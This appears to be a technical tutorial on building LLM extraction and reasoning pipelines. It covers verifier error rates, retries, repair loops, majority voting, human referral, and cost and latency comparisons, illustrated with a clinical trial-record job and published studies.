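The verifier's accuracy may be lower than reported on new proofs, because the software apparently used the 100 proofs to improve the prompt, although they were separate from the benchmark. Verifiers with 90% accuracy can also give a model very different scores. On an equal mix of correct and wrong proofs, a verifier that accepted every correct proof and 20% of the wrong ones would be 90% accurate, and so would one that rejected every wrong proof and 20% of the correct ones. If a model got 30% of its proofs right, the first verifier would give it a score of 44% and the second would give it 24%.

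The research group therefore measures both rates. It collects 200 correct and 100 wrong records from its current and earlier pipelines, including seeded errors of the kinds that code misses. It splits the records in half, keeping those from the same trial report together. The group uses one half to write the criteria and choose a threshold, and keeps the other for the final measurement.

A judge from a different model family examines each record in the first half five times. These results, like the rest of the example, are invented:

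| Reject the record after | Correct records rejected, of 100 | Wrong records rejected, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more adverse verdicts | 14 | 44 |
| 2 or more | 7 | 40 |
| 3 or more | 3 | 36 |
| 5 | 1 | 24 |

The group can tolerate losing 5% of its correct records, so it sets the threshold at three adverse verdicts. It then runs the judge on the second half without changing anything. The judge accepts 96 of the 100 correct records and 16 of the 50 wrong ones, a true acceptance rate of 96% and a false acceptance rate of 32%. Because there are only 50 wrong records, the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate is wide, from 21% to 46%.

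If the sample is typical, the five original code checks would accept about 980 of the 1,000 records in the full job, 950 of them correct and 30 wrong. Of these, the judge would accept about 912 correct records and ten wrong ones, raising precision from 96.9% to 99.0%. Given the uncertainty in the false acceptance rate, between 6 and 14 wrong records would remain.

The judge would also reject about 58 records, and 38 of them would be correct. Most rejections would be false alarms because so few wrong records remain. Even so, a person who read those 58 reports would find about 20 of the 30 remaining errors without reading the other 922.

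These rates apply only to this generator, this judge and reports like those in the sample. The group should measure them again whenever it changes either model, the criteria or the type of report. This includes switching to a better generator, because its remaining errors may be harder to detect.

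## Retrying, repairing, voting and referring to a person

In the full job of 1,000 trial reports, the group's code checks would reject about 20 records and its judge another 58. Of these 78 records, 43 are correct and 35 are wrong, but the group cannot tell which without more work. It can draw again (make a new call with the same input), return the record to the model with a list of faults to repair, collect several answers and take a vote, or refer the record to a person.

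| Response | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Draw again | The model is right on some attempts, and the verifier can tell which | The model repeats a wrong answer until the verifier accepts it |
| Repair | The list of faults is accurate, and the model can act on it | A false alarm spoils a correct record |
| Vote | The right answer is more common than any one wrong answer | Most attempts contain the same mistake |
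| Refer | A person has the time and knowledge to do better | The person overlooks the error too |

### Drawing again

Take again the generator that gets 78% of records right and the verifier that accepts 95% of correct records and 30% of wrong ones. On the first attempt, the verifier rejects 19.3% of all records. Suppose the pipeline draws again after each rejection, up to three attempts in all. If the attempts are independent, the model has the same 78% chance of being right each time, whichever record it is working on. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the share that ends correct, and the other two shares follow from it:

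```
a  =  p × t                   chance that an attempt is
                              correct and accepted
s  =  p × t + (1 - p) × f     chance that an attempt is accepted

correct after N attempts      =  (a / s) × (1 - (1 - s)^N)
wrong after N attempts        =  (1 - a / s) × (1 - (1 - s)^N)
unresolved after N attempts   =  (1 - s)^N
```

As before, *p* is the generator's accuracy, and *t* and *f* are the verifier's true and false acceptance rates, so the verifier's precision is *a* / *s*, or 91.8%. The chance of three rejections in a row is 0.193³, or 0.7%. After three attempts, about 91% of records are correct, 8% are wrong and 1% are unresolved.

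The extra attempts get nearly all the rejected records accepted, but the precision of accepted records is still 91.8%, so no number of attempts can raise the share of correct records above that.

Retries also affect how strict the verifier should be. Iyengar analysed an agent that repairs faults in real software, with a language model checking each repair. When the agent had only one attempt, the check lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected good repairs and the agent could not try again. The best policy was to use no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two and a stricter check with four or more. That test counted unresolved cases as failures. In the trial-report job, unresolved records go to a person, so a strict check is useful even on the first attempt.

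### Errors that repeat

Suppose instead that the model gets the same 22% of records wrong on every attempt, while the verifier still judges each attempt afresh. After three attempts, the verifier has accepted nearly all the correct records, 0.78 × (1 − 0.05³) or 78.0% of the total. But it has also accepted wrong records amounting to 0.22 × (1 − 0.7³), or 14.5% of the total, because each had up to three chances to pass. Only 84.4% of the accepted records are correct, and more attempts lower that share.

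| Attempts allowed | Precision, independent errors | Unresolved | Precision, fixed errors | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 19.3% | 91.8% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 3.7% | 87.4% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 91.8% | 0.7% | 84.4% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 91.8% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 0.6% |

If the generator repeats the same errors on every retry, precision falls towards 78%, the generator's own accuracy, and the gain from the verifier disappears. The verifier may also repeat its errors. If it always gave the same verdict on the same record, precision would stay at 91.8%, and 19.3% of records would stay unresolved, however many calls the group made.

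Real tasks fall between these extremes, often closer to the bad one. In data that Iyengar analysed, an older model, Llama-3-8B, solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It solved 61%, because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in a second model, Gemma-7B, would have added 5 percentage points if the models' failures were independent, but it added 1.6 because the two tended to fail on the same problems.

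Programmers met this problem early because they often use unit tests as the verifier. According to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests for the harder tasks that remain. When the researchers penalized each false acceptance, further attempts soon did more harm than good. Stronger models can also have this problem. On one set of programming problems, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

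In the group's own sample, the model's answers varied between runs for only four of the 13 wrong fields, so rerunning the model can help only with those four.

Changing the input or the model between attempts may prevent some errors from recurring every time. The group could reword the field's definition, put the report's tables before its text or use a different model. It would still need to test whether the new attempts are right more often, because the verifier might accept a new wrong answer.

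### Repairing from a fault report

A repair call gives the model the source, its previous answer and a list of faults. This can be more efficient than generating a new answer if the fault is specific and easy to confirm, such as a dose without a unit. The model can fix that field and leave the rest unchanged.

Cheng and colleagues found that the old answer can also mislead the model, and tests by Samanta and colleagues showed that a false alarm can make it change a right answer. After a repair, a program should therefore rerun every check and compare the two versions. If the model was told to fix the dose and also changed the number of participants, the group has reason to distrust the repair.

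Some failures require a new approach. Ju and colleagues describe how the Rethlas generator, when all its plans for a proof have failed, looks for obstacles shared by the attempts and uses them to write new plans. A repair call given only the latest draft and its faults would probably keep patching the same plan.

### The Olympiad pipeline of 2025

A well-known repair loop comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems that require full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model for every step:

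```
1  SOLVE     write a proof
2  IMPROVE   review the proof and continue working on it
3  VERIFY    list critical errors and gaps in the argument
4  REVIEW    delete listed faults that are not real (optional)
5  CORRECT   revise the proof and return to step 3
6  DECIDE    accept after five clean verifications;
             reject if serious faults persist
```

The second step was partly a way around a limit on reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always used them all on the first draft. A second call gave it up to 32,768 more.

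The verifier was prompted to find faults without fixing them. If it found a critical error, it skipped the steps that depended on that error but still checked independent parts of the proof. If it found a gap, it assumed the conclusion was true and carried on, so one report could list faults throughout the proof.

Requiring five passes makes acceptance much stricter. If a verifier accepted 95% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, and its verdicts were independent, 77% of correct proofs and 0.2% of wrong ones would pass all five checks. Huang and Yang did not measure these rates. In their experience, if the verifier missed a critical error, it usually found the error when run again. But the same model wrote and checked the proofs, so some errors were probably harder to catch than this calculation suggests.

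With each of three models, the pipeline solved five of the six problems. (The paper reports this as 85.7%, but five of six is 83.3%.) Huang and Yang took their baseline from *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released competitions. In that test, each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and chose the best one for people to grade.

| Model | Best of 32 | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
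| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

This comparison does not control for the amount of computation. The baseline stopped at 32 drafts, while Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure, with all its rounds of checking and correction, until it produced a solution. Part of the gain may come from more attempts and more reasoning. A later test by MathArena is stronger evidence that the method carries over to other problems. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a new contest for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5% and the model alone scored 57.7%, though the pipeline again used more computation.

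All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini's proof assumed that every tile in a grid lay on one side or the other of certain empty squares, but a tile can extend across both sides. The repair loop never produced the idea the problem needed.

Later systems ran the same loop on a larger scale. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 Olympiad with three versions of one open-weight model. For each problem, it first generated 384 proofs from eight different prompts. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. Otherwise it revised up to 16 of the best proofs using the verifiers' criticisms, for at most eight rounds. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal threshold.

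Sixteen verdicts did not remove the errors that the verifiers shared. The system's own scores totalled about 32 points, as did those that a separate jury of models gave after the contest. All of the excess over the official score came from two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this overscoring to a blind spot common to model verifiers. They also found that a second version of the model solved problems that the first could not, while doubling the attempts from one version added little.

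The benefit of such a system also depends on how good the model already is. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compared models on the 2026 problems in two harnesses, the provider's own coding agent and AutoFyn. A harness is the software around a model, including its prompts, tools and checks. GLM 5.2 scored 11.3 points higher in AutoFyn and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.0 points higher, while Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote was the first AI to earn full marks in the official contest.

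Developers now use the same loop on research problems. Ju and colleagues mention Aletheia, an agent with a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. It solved six of ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published.

### Taking a vote

Voting needs no verifier, but *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out two conditions that must hold for it to work. Software must be able to tell which answers are the same, and the right answer must be more likely than any other single answer. The first condition rules out essays. Trial records also need some care, because "40 mg" and "20 mg twice daily" should count as votes for the same answer.

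It also matters whether the vote is on whole records or single fields. Suppose five runs each fill in twelve fields, and each gets a different field wrong. No two records agree, so a vote on whole records has no winner, but a vote on each field picks the right value by at least four to one. The group would still vote on related fields together, because voting on them separately can mix values from different treatment groups, just as separate calls can.

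A correct answer can appear among the samples and still lose the majority vote. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each problem and found many problems on which correct answers were rare. In Iyengar's analysis of the same data, Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the mathematics problems, but the majority answer was correct on about 43%.

Correlation between votes limits what more of them can add. If every pair of votes has correlation *ρ*, then *N* votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

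```
effective votes  =  N / (1 + (N - 1) × ρ)
```

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated samples from one model. At 0.53, nine votes are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more votes can't raise that above 1.9. At 0.97, nine votes are equivalent to barely more than one.

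Using many different models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the other models sometimes outvoted it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found that the best single judge did better than a panel of nine. A developer needs labelled examples to find the best model, and can use the same examples to compare that model with the vote.

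Agreement can also give false confidence. In a simple model from *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question, and a shared failure sometimes raises all their error rates at once. Suppose, with invented rates, that each vote is normally wrong 10% of the time, but that in 5% of cases a misleading passage raises that rate to 90%. A unanimous vote would then be wrong 5% of the time. If the votes were always independent, with a 10% error rate, a unanimous vote would be wrong about once in 387 million.

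The same problem affects repeated checks by a verifier. Iyengar shows that, when attempts are plentiful, a majority vote among judges lowers precision if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, using nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. A third of the wrong answers had convinced at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote made their acceptance more certain. On a set of difficult science questions, wrong answers split the judges more often, and nine calls raised the final success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

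### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when steps are small and their errors are mostly independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call in the system, MAKER, received the disk positions, the previous move and a written strategy, and returned the next move and the new positions.

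For every move, MAKER collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose a call gives the right answer with probability *p* and one particular wrong answer with probability 1 − *p*. This assumption is cautious because real errors are usually spread over several wrong answers.

Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, with *w* wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones. Its probability is *p*^(*w*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*. Swapping every vote turns it into a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*) × *p*^*w*. The second probability is the first multiplied by ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*. This factor is the same for every pair of sequences, so it is also the ratio between the total chances of losing and winning:

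```
P(wrong step) / P(correct step)  =  ((1 - p) / p)^k

P(correct step)  =  1 / (1 + ((1 - p) / p)^k)

P(all s steps correct)  =  P(correct step)^s
```

The second line follows because the two chances add up to 1. With *p* = 0.99, the ratio (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, so each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong step about 99 times less likely.

| Lead required (*k*) | Wrong steps | Chance that a million steps are all correct |
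|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The lead needed for a given chance of success, *P*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps:

```
k  =  ln(P^(-1/s) - 1) / ln((1 - p) / p),  rounded up
```

For a 95% chance of finishing without an error at *p* = 0.99, a million steps need a lead of four votes and a billion steps need six. The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, which made roughly one error per 1,000 steps, so a lead of three was enough. The run completed every move correctly.

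MAKER discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens and generated another. Long answers were often confused, and the error rate rose to around 10% beyond about 700 tokens. In one case, the model misread which disk was on top, listed three legal moves when there should have been one, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of tokens.

Discarding malformed answers had little effect on the average error rate because they were rare. It mainly reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. When a program repaired the format of malformed answers and kept them, there were far more of these steps than there would have been if the errors were independent.

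That result seems to conflict with Kotte's finding that many malformed records contained the right values. The results probably differ because the formatting errors had different causes. A code fence around valid JSON has little bearing on whether the values inside are right, while an answer that breaks off in the middle of an argument suggests that the model had trouble with the task itself. The group can compare the accuracy of repaired and well-formed records in its labelled sample before discarding anything. Discarding an answer also loses less work when the answer covers one small step rather than a whole trial report.

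### What the votes cost

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 1 with probability *p* and reduces it by 1 with probability 1 − *p*. On average the lead grows by 2*p* − 1 per vote, so reaching a lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes. If *c* is the cost of one call and *v* is the share of answers that the system does not discard, then:

```
total cost  ≈  c × s × k / (v × (2p - 1))
```

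At *p* = 0.99 and a lead of four, a step takes about 4.1 valid votes. At *p* = 0.60, a 95% chance of completing a million steps would require a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per step. Choosing a model therefore means weighing its price per call against its accuracy. In the Hanoi task, a cheap model without reasoning was accurate enough, and several more expensive models would have cost more overall even if they had made no errors. Because the votes for a step can run in parallel, voting increases the cost more than the waiting time.

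Giving each call several steps raises the total cost, because a vote counts towards an answer only if the whole sequence matches. With *m* steps per call, the total cost is divided by *p*^(*m*−1). At *p* = 0.99, calls of 500 steps would cost over 100 times as much as calls of one step, even after allowing for the slightly smaller lead they need. This calculation slightly underestimates the cost of small steps, because it assumes that a call's cost is proportional to its number of steps, but every call also has to include the instructions and the current state.

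These formulas apply to a narrow class of tasks. The researchers supplied a strategy known to solve the puzzle, and the number of steps was fixed in advance. Ordinary code could have produced the same moves. They tried a more general version, in which a model also divides up the task, on multiplication. It was right on every pair of five-digit numbers tested and on 95% of six-digit pairs. Neither the puzzle nor multiplication is as open-ended as planning a piece of research.

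Voting also requires errors to be only weakly correlated. In a trial of 10,000 steps, two separate runs never erred on the same step. Still, one step in the full run needed 18 votes. Many answers mistook the wrong end of a list for the top of a stack, and so moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Some of these wrote the new positions differently from the rest, which split the wrong votes between two answers.

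If a step has one dominant wrong answer and *p* is below 0.5, voting lowers the chance of getting the right answer. At *p* = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a lead of three and 16% with a lead of four. A run that includes such a step has at most the same chance of success, however reliable the other steps are. In the trial reports, one such step is extracting the number of participants from a table that consistently misleads the model.

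### When to stop and when to refer

If a pipeline treats all accepted answers alike, it should stop at the first one, since further draws cannot improve the result. In Iyengar's tests on programming problems, stopping there gave almost the same success rate as using the full budget and cost 5 to 25% less. Knowing when to stop is harder if the verifier only ranks answers or never accepts one. At the 2026 Olympiad, Moshkov and colleagues' system had found all six of its final proofs after about 707 million tokens, but finishing the rounds in progress brought the total to 2.31 billion.

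A pipeline also needs to stop when it is making no progress. If the same fault comes back after a repair, the model has probably misunderstood the source or the check is wrong, and another repair is unlikely to help. If a vote has no winner after a set number of answers, the question may be ambiguous. The pipeline still needs a fixed limit on attempts, because the model can produce a new fault each time.

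Whether to refer a record to a person depends on the chance that it is wrong and on the cost of an error:

```
refer if   chance that the record is wrong
           × cost of a wrong record   >   cost of a review
```

Suppose it takes ten minutes to review a record, and ten hours to trace and correct a wrong one that reaches the statistical analysis. The group should then refer a record to a person if it has more than a 1.7% chance of being wrong (10 minutes / 600 minutes). Of the 922 records that pass the code checks and the judge on the first attempt, about ten (1.1%) are wrong, so the group can accept them. Of the 78 rejected records, 45% are wrong.

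The group could still try to save some reading by giving those 78 records two more attempts. Suppose this has the following invented results:

| After two more attempts | Records |
|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | 44 |
| Accepted and wrong | 12 |
| Still rejected | 22 |

Retrying saves the group 56 reviews, or a little over nine hours. But it more than doubles the number of wrong records in the database, from ten to 22, and correcting the extra 12 would take 120 hours. Among the records accepted after a retry, 21% are wrong, far above the 1.7% limit. The group should therefore send the rejected records straight to a person, which takes 13 hours. If correcting a wrong record took only 30 minutes, the limit would be 33% and retrying would be better.

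This rule assumes that the reviewer always finds the error. If reviewers corrected only 80% of wrong records, the limit would rise to 2.1%. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a system for research in economic theory, warns that reviewing a verifier's findings can also go wrong. The findings of its verifier included false alarms about conventions and demands for unnecessary generality, and a person had to separate these from the real errors. The study did not measure how often that person was wrong.

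The group can make the review more reliable by showing the reviewer the field's definition and the relevant pages before the model's value. The reviewer fills in the doubtful field and then compares that answer with the model's. If the report is ambiguous, it may be right to note this in the record or ask the people who ran the trial.

If the group reviewed only rejected records, it would miss errors that pass every check. It therefore also reviews 50 accepted records chosen at random. This sample is too small to confirm an error rate of 1%, but if a change in the reports or the model raised the rate to 10%, the sample would contain at least one error 99.5% of the time.

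The original design allowed two retries for every rejected record. The new rules allow them only when there is no complete answer to judge:

```
unreadable or unfinished record     draw again, at most twice,
                                    then refer

complete record that fails a        refer, with the report, the
code check or the judge             record and the list of faults

record that passes every check      accept, and refer 50
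                                    chosen at random
```

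## Comparing a pipeline with a single call on accuracy, cost and delay

For each trial report, the group's pipeline makes three extraction calls and five judge calls, and about one record in eight goes to a person. A single call is much cheaper and returns a result sooner. To choose between them, the group needs to know the full cost of a record and the time it takes under each, and the consequences of a wrong record in the database.

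### What a record costs

Providers charge different rates for input and output tokens. They charge much less for a *cached prefix*, which is text at the start of an input that they have already processed for an earlier call. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives these list prices per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 5: $2 for input, $10 for output, $2.50 for input written to the cache, and $0.20 for input read from it.

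Suppose a report is 7,000 tokens long and each call adds 1,000 tokens of instructions and other text. An extraction call produces 400 tokens and a judge call produces 300. At these prices, a single call costs $0.020. The pipeline sends the report eight times, but the storage price applies only twice, once for each model, because the judge comes from another model family and cannot use the first model's stored results. The table assumes that both models have the same prices.

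| Calls | Report | Other input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | $0.0175 | $0.0020 | $0.0040 | $0.0235 |
| Participants and result | $0.0028 | $0.0040 | $0.0080 | $0.0148 |
| First judge call | $0.0175 | $0.0020 | $0.0030 | $0.0225 |
| Four more judge calls | $0.0056 | $0.0080 | $0.0120 | $0.0256 |
| All eight | $0.0434 | $0.0160 | $0.0270 | $0.0864 |

Without caching, the eight calls would cost $0.155. The caching discount applies only to the text that two inputs share from the first token onwards, so the report has to come before the instructions that differ between stages. CodeScribe, the agent software that Dhruv's team built, also puts the text that changes at every step after the cached text.

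Retries raise the cost. If the checks reject each attempt with probability *r* and the pipeline allows *N* attempts, the average number of attempts is (1 − *r*^*N*) / (1 − *r*). With a 10% rejection rate and one retry allowed, the average is 1.1. A second attempt costs $0.054 because both models have already stored the report. Including retries, the average record costs about $0.09.

Human review costs far more than the model calls. At $30 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $5, more than 50 times as much as the eight model calls for a report. Under the group's current rules, a person reads the 78 rejected records and 50 others chosen at random. For the 1,000 reports, those reviews cost $640 and the calls about $86. A judge that raised fewer false alarms would therefore save more money than a cheaper model.

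### The break-even price of an error

```
cost per error avoided  =  extra cost per record
                           / gain in record accuracy
```

Suppose that, on a batch of badly scanned reports, a single call gets 78% of records right at $0.02 each. A pipeline that resamples after a rejection, with no human review, gets 92% right at $0.09 each. For each record, the pipeline costs $0.07 more and avoids 0.14 errors on average, so each error avoided costs $0.50. The pipeline is worth using if a wrong record costs the group more than that. The $0.50 figure is uncertain because it depends on the estimated accuracy gain. If the 95% interval for the gain ran from 8 to 20 percentage points, the cost per error avoided would range from $0.88 down to $0.35.

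The average can hide a stage that is poor value. Suppose the three extraction calls alone get 90% right for $0.038 per record, or about $0.15 per error avoided. The judge and the retries then add the last two points for another $0.053 per record, or about $2.70 per error avoided. Each stage should be compared with the pipeline without that stage, because a comparison with the single call also counts the gains from the other stages.

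In the main job, the repaired single call would leave about 65 wrong records in 1,000. The pipeline would leave about ten, assuming its reviewers correct every wrong record they read. The extra calls and all 128 reviews cost about $706, or roughly $13 for each of the 55 errors avoided. Tracing a wrong record through the statistical analysis takes ten hours and costs $300, so the pipeline is well worth the extra cost for this job.

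### The longest path

When calls run side by side, only the slowest one holds up the next stage. The delay for a record is therefore the length of the longest chain of calls that must wait for one another. With invented times:

```
TREATMENT --+--> RESULT --------+--> JUDGE 1 --> JUDGES 2-5
   6 s      |      8 s          |      5 s          5 s
            +--> PARTICIPANTS --+
                   6 s

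all eight calls, one after another   45 s
longest path                         24 s
```

Speeding up the participants call would not reduce the delay, because the result call takes longer. The four later judge calls wait for the first so that they can use its cached copy of the report. Starting all five at once would save five seconds but cost about five cents more per record. That might be worthwhile for a website with a customer waiting, but not for 1,000 reports that can be processed overnight.

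Records that need a retry take longer, so the group should look at the slowest records as well as the average. The length of the whole job depends mainly on the reviewers, since 128 reviews take about 21 hours. Dhruv's team kept agents from getting too far ahead of their reviewers by not letting them open a new group of files while three finished groups were waiting for approval.

### One agent against teams of agents

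A team of agents can look better than a single bare prompt simply because the team has tools and more steps. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline, a single agent that could take up to 15 steps and call a search helper. They rebuilt six published team designs on the same software, with the same tools and the same model, GPT-4.1. In these designs, agents debate answers, exchange messages in fixed roles, delegate work or revise the team's prompts. They ran each design three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks.

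| Design | Right answers | Tokens, compared with the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 times |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 times |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 times |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 times |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 times |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 times |

Five of the six teams were less accurate than the single agent in every run. Three of those five used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, so they are still an option when low cost matters more than accuracy. The other two, ChatEval and LLM-Debate, cost more than the single agent.

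EvoAgent scored about three points higher than the single agent, but used roughly 207,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. About two thirds of the net gain came from BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. On 30 competition mathematics problems, EvoAgent scored 37%, compared with 49% for the single agent.

ChatEval did best on the benchmark most like the trial records, which counts an answer as right only if it follows every instruction in the prompt. It got 85% right, compared with 63% for the single agent, but used nearly 14 times as many tokens. That is about 920,000 extra tokens per additional right answer, which could be worth using for a contract clause but not for a product description.

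Some teams of agents reached the right answer but did not return it. In one ChatEval run on school arithmetic, Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with the final one on 371 problems. The discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and corrected six. In one case, the agents' messages still contained the right answer but the final output did not. Developers can detect such losses by saving each stage's answers and scoring them against the labelled sample.

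The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches and reading files. Jarvis got 47% right with fewer tokens than the single agent, which got 38%. EvoAgent got 36% with more than three times the single agent's tokens. When Fu et al. switched the model to Qwen3-32B, all six teams scored below the single agent. Each result comes from one run, so the order of designs with similar scores means little.

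A further GAIA run suggests that the software around the agents can matter more than their number. A team of four roles in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the same GPT-4.1 model and got 67% right with about a ninth of the single agent's tokens. Its tools and limits also differed from the other designs, so it is unclear which difference produced the gain. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by now, and newer models may give different results.

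### One model playing every role

In most teams, all the agents are the same model with different instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) asks what happens if one agent plays the roles in turn within a single conversation. If every step has the same instruction and sees the same text as before, and the tools and random choices also match, the outputs must be identical. Only the cost changes:

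```
separate agents:  sum over steps of
                  (all text visible at the step + output)

one agent:        sum over steps of
                  (text added since the last step + output)
```

The second sum is smaller whenever the roles share text. The researchers tested this on workflows that a search program called AFlow had designed, with GPT-4o mini in every role.

| Test | Score, separate agents | Score, one agent | Cost, separate agents | Cost, one agent |
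|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | $0.39 | $0.28 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 93.6 | 92.9 | $1.13 | $0.70 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.6 | 53.8 | $2.34 | $2.04 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 72.1 | 68.4 | $1.44 | $0.53 |
| DROP (reading) | 83.1 | 81.1 | $0.77 | $0.35 |

Over the six tests, the cost fell by 35% and the average score by 1.2 points. Most of the drop in score came from HotpotQA and the other two tests in the lower half of the table. The single agent received the whole conversation at each step, which was more than the separate agents had received, and the extra text may have made it less accurate.

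Removing stages saved more than merging them. The researchers' own search program, OneFlow, uses one model to propose workflows and a second to trim them. When separate agents ran its workflows, they matched AFlow's average score at about a third of the total cost. Running each workflow in a single conversation saved a further 20%.

The researchers simulated the single agent's dollar costs by counting the final conversation once, as if reading stored text were free. When they measured Qwen3-8B on their own hardware, the single agent saved little or no time. It ran AFlow's workflow in 53.5 seconds, compared with 55.0 for separate calls. With OneFlow's workflow, it was slightly slower than separate calls and completed 31% fewer problems per second.

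Dhruv's team measured token use on a real job, translating a particle physics program from Fortran to C++. Software tested every translated file against the original program's numerical results. In one arrangement, many agents translated files in parallel and another agent merged their work. In the other, an author agent and a reviewer agent took turns in a loop. With Claude Opus 5 in every role and the same underlying software, both arrangements completed the same 15 files in 69 minutes. The parallel workflow cost $43.68 and the loop cost $17.76, about 40% as much.

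Dhruv and colleagues attribute the gap to repeated reading. Each file was small compared with the background material an agent had to read first, and every parallel agent read that material separately. The parallel agents saved no time overall because their work still had to go through a single merging step.

The 40% figure comes from a single run of each arrangement. Both runs started with a note from an earlier run that led them to skip an awkward file. A later run of the loop, without the note, translated a different mix of files at $1.88 per file, compared with $2.91 for the workflow, which reduces the saving to about a third.

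The same experiments show why price per token is a poor guide to cost. Claude Sonnet 5's rates are 40% of those for Opus 5, but in the CodeScribe version of the loop, Sonnet 5 made 130 to 148 tool calls per finished file, compared with 25 to 30 for Opus 5. A finished file cost about $2 with Sonnet 5 and $1 with Opus 5. For the trial reports, the equivalent of cost per finished file is cost per correct record.

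### The case that training absorbs the harness

Many pipelines make up for something models could not do when the pipelines were built. If newer models can do it unaided, the extra stages only add cost. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?*, tested this on machine learning competitions that people had already entered. Agents had 24 hours and one graphics processor to build a model from the competition's data, and the main measure was how often their entry would have won a medal.

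The researchers added the parts of a typical harness one at a time, using the open-weight model GLM 5.2. The largest gain came from letting the model work with files and run its own code. Without that access, it had to write a whole program as text, which the harness then ran. The researchers then tried four strategies for deciding which earlier solution to improve. The best and worst strategies differed by 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard (95% interval −1.4 to 6.6), so the choice of strategy had no clear effect.

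They then replaced the search program with a single session, called Malena, which the software merely prompted to continue whenever it stopped. Malena won medals more often than any of the four strategies, and adding more agents did not improve it. On 14 competitions, Malena's medal rate was 56%, compared with 45% when the agent could delegate to helpers, 52% with three independent sessions, and 33% when those three sessions could message each other.

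Malena also matched or beat four published harnesses that used the same strong models. With GLM 5.2, it won medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best rival. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one elaborate harness had a higher average than Malena, although the intervals overlapped. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that training for coding work has replaced much of the support harnesses once supplied, and that weaker models may still need that support.

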